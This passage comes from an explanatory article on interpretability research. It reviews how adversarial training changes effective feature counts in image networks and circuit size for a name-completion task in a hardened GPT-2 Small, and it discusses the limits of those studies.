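which is zero whenever u lies between −b and b. The robust classifier for Shah and colleagues' ten-feature data used the same function. The hardened model is thus more complicated than a linear one as a formula, while its individual neurons are easier to interpret than those of a standard network.

Purification and Elimadi's result need not conflict. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, every pattern contributes about equally to the label, so a network gains nothing by dropping any of them. Elimadi's data, by contrast, contain 70 features that are of little use to a network.

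### Counting features by entropy

A third possibility is that a hardened network represents more features than before. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that this happens in some networks, using a count that works without knowing the true features:

1. Train an SAE on a layer's activations and run it on many inputs.
2. Add up each dictionary entry's strength over all the inputs, and divide by the grand total. This gives entry i a share pᵢ.
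3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the activity spreads over the entries, and convert it into an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

4. Divide F by the number of neurons. A result above 1 indicates superposition.

If four entries each have a share of 25%, F is 4. If one has 85% and the other three have 5% each, F is 1.8, because the three small entries add little. In toy models with known features, the count that Bereska and colleagues obtained through an SAE correlated at 0.94 with the count taken directly from the weights.

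They then applied it to networks trained with PGD on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR10, varying the networks' size and, in many tests, the number of classes. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce the count. It did so only under some conditions, which fall into two regimes.

Adversarial training adds features when the task is easy for the size of the network (the abundance regime) and removes them when the task is hard or the network is small (the scarcity regime). With two classes, the number of features rose to as much as twice that of the standard network. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers. Among single-layer networks, those with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

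Both regimes can occur in one network. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers grew to have up to four times as many as before. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the late layers no longer gained features. They suggest that early layers process fine detail that attackers can easily exploit, while late layers can safely add features that represent the content of the image.

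Some of their results don't fit this pattern. With three classes, mild adversarial training often added features and stronger training then removed them. A few networks also had fewer features with two classes than with three. The ratio of difficulty to capacity predicts the direction of the effect in most cases, but nobody can yet predict where a given network will switch from one regime to the other.

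### Why the studies disagree

The two regimes can account for much of the disagreement. A model built to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions is short of room, so it belongs in the scarcity regime. ResNet-18 on ImageNet probably does too, since it has to distinguish 1,000 classes. Bereska and colleagues saw the late layers grow on CIFAR10, where the same architecture has much more room because there are only ten classes.

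But the studies also measured different things:

| Study | Network | Measure | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Toy model | Squared weights per dimension | Lower |
| Gorton and Lewis | ResNet-18, ImageNet | SAE error with a fixed number of active entries | Lower |
| Elimadi | Toy model | Features with a nonzero weight | Fewer |
| Bereska and colleagues | Small networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 | Spread of activity over SAE entries | Higher or lower |

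The two SAE measures can move in opposite directions. If a layer has 100 equally common features and each input contains exactly one of them, its effective count is 100, and an SAE allowed eight active entries can reconstruct it perfectly. If another layer has 20 features that are all present in every input at varying strengths, its count is about 20, but an SAE with the same limit has to leave out twelve of them. Hardened networks could therefore have both a higher count and better reconstruction. Applying both measures to the same pairs of networks would show whether they do.

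Bereska and colleagues pooled measurements on clean and attacked inputs to estimate how the feature count changes with the training budget, but their baseline for the standard network used only clean inputs. Because attacked inputs can activate more features, as Gorton and Lewis found, pooling could make hardened networks appear to have gained features. Bereska and colleagues report that the gap between clean and attacked inputs was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial.

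None of these measures shows whether a person can understand the features. The count can rise because one muddled feature has split into two clear ones, which makes the network easier to understand, or because the network has added many obscure ones. A lower count does not necessarily make a network easier to understand either. In Bereska and colleagues' tests, dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, cut the effective number of features by up to half, but earlier research had found that it makes single neurons respond to more unrelated things.

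Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their results complicate the usual explanation that robust models seem easier to interpret simply because they have fewer features. If that were the reason, hardened networks in the abundance regime, which have more features, should be harder to interpret than standard ones. Counting features cannot show whether this is true. Researchers could test it directly by showing people features from standard and hardened networks, without saying which is which, and measuring how well they predict the inputs that activate each feature.

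### The size of a circuit in GPT-2 Small

Clear features don't show how the network combines them. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task, and its size is a more direct measure of how much someone has to reverse-engineer. Elimadi (2026) compared circuits in standard and hardened versions of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*.

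All versions started from the same released model and trained on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. The control trained normally. The others also trained on attacked text, using a ten-step form of PGD. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attack altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The main hardened model trained with a budget of 10% of the average embedding's size, and attacked text made up half the weight in its loss. An attack raised the control's loss by 1.642 and the hardened model's by 0.362. The hardened model also passed a check for gradient masking, since a one-step attack did nearly as much damage as a ten-step one. No typed text produces these altered embeddings, so the results do not show how the model would handle misleading prompts.

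The model had to complete sentences with the correct name, such as "Anna" after "Anna and Tom went to the station, and Tom gave a ticket to". Both versions got this right more than 99% of the time, which matters because a model that has partly lost an ability may have a smaller circuit for that reason alone.

Elimadi first compared features, using SAEs with 12,288 entries on the activations entering the eighth of the model's 12 blocks. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the hardened model than for the control. On the name prompts, 1,196 of the hardened model's SAE features were active at the relevant words, 26% fewer than the control's 1,612. Covering 90% of the estimated influence on the answer took 276 features in the hardened model and 343 in the control. Each figure is a little over a fifth of that model's active features, so influence was no more concentrated in the hardened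 model, which just had fewer active features.

The circuits came from a graph of the model with 156 parts: 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks that process each word separately. The graph has 32,491 edges, or connections. The procedure was:

1. Estimate from gradients how much each edge contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the k edges with the largest estimates. Give every other edge the value it would have if the two names in the prompt were swapped.
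3. Measure Y, the score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one, and calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F(k)=\frac{Y_{\text{circuit}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{full}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

4. Increase k until the faithfulness reaches a chosen target.

If Y is 4 for the full model and −4 with the names swapped, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8/8, or 85%. The results for the control and the main hardened model were:

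| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Hardened model | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

To reproduce 70% of the behaviour, the standard model needed a smaller circuit than the hardened one, with 512 edges instead of 1,000. At 85%, both models needed 1,000 edges. At 90%, the hardened model still needed 1,000, while the standard model needed 4,000. At 95%, the hardened model needed 2,000 and the standard model needed 16,000, nearly half of its graph. Having fewer active features therefore did not guarantee a smaller circuit, and hardening reduced circuit size only when the circuit had to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour.

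The gaps are less precise than they look. Elimadi tried only a few values of k, so a circuit reported as having 4,000 edges could have anywhere from 2,001 to 4,000, and the true ratio at 90% lies between about 2 and 8. The standard model's curve is also almost flat from 1,000 to 8,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness becomes a large difference in circuit size. At 1,000 edges the models are only four percentage points apart. The hardened model's curve passes 95% at 2,000 edges, drops to 92% at 4,000 and stays above 95% only from 8,000. Requiring the circuit to stay above the target would reduce the gap at 95% from eightfold to twofold.

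The finding that hardened models need fewer edges held up better. Three other hardened models that passed the masking check needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. In a new pair trained on a different collection of web text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the hardened model needed 1,000 and 2,000. But each set of texts had only one standard model, and Elimadi did not measure how much circuit sizes would vary across repeated runs of standard training. The circuits also come from a single set of 200 prompts.

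The circuits may also be smaller because the search ranked edges more accurately in the hardened model. It ranks them by using gradients to estimate each edge's effect, and these estimates are more accurate when curvature is low, as it tends to be after adversarial training. The search could therefore have found a smaller circuit in the hardened model even if the smallest possible circuits in both models are the same size. Anyone using the same tools would still benefit, but the mechanism itself would be no simpler. Replacing the values of a sample of edges, one at a time, and measuring the effects would show whether the rankings are equally accurate in both models.

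Only the name task allows a fair comparison. On a second task, completing a date range with a later year, hardening lowered the model's score from 0.671 to 0.442. The hardened model's circuit for 95% faithfulness was again smaller, at 2,000 edges compared with 8,000, but that may be because the model was worse at the task. The lower score also shows that hardening weakened the model in a way that was not visible on the name task.

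The study is a September 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, and no one seems to have replicated it on a larger model. The result could well change with size, because a much larger model has more spare capacity for a task this simple. If Bereska and colleagues' regimes apply to language models, adversarial training might add features and connections to the larger model instead of removing them.
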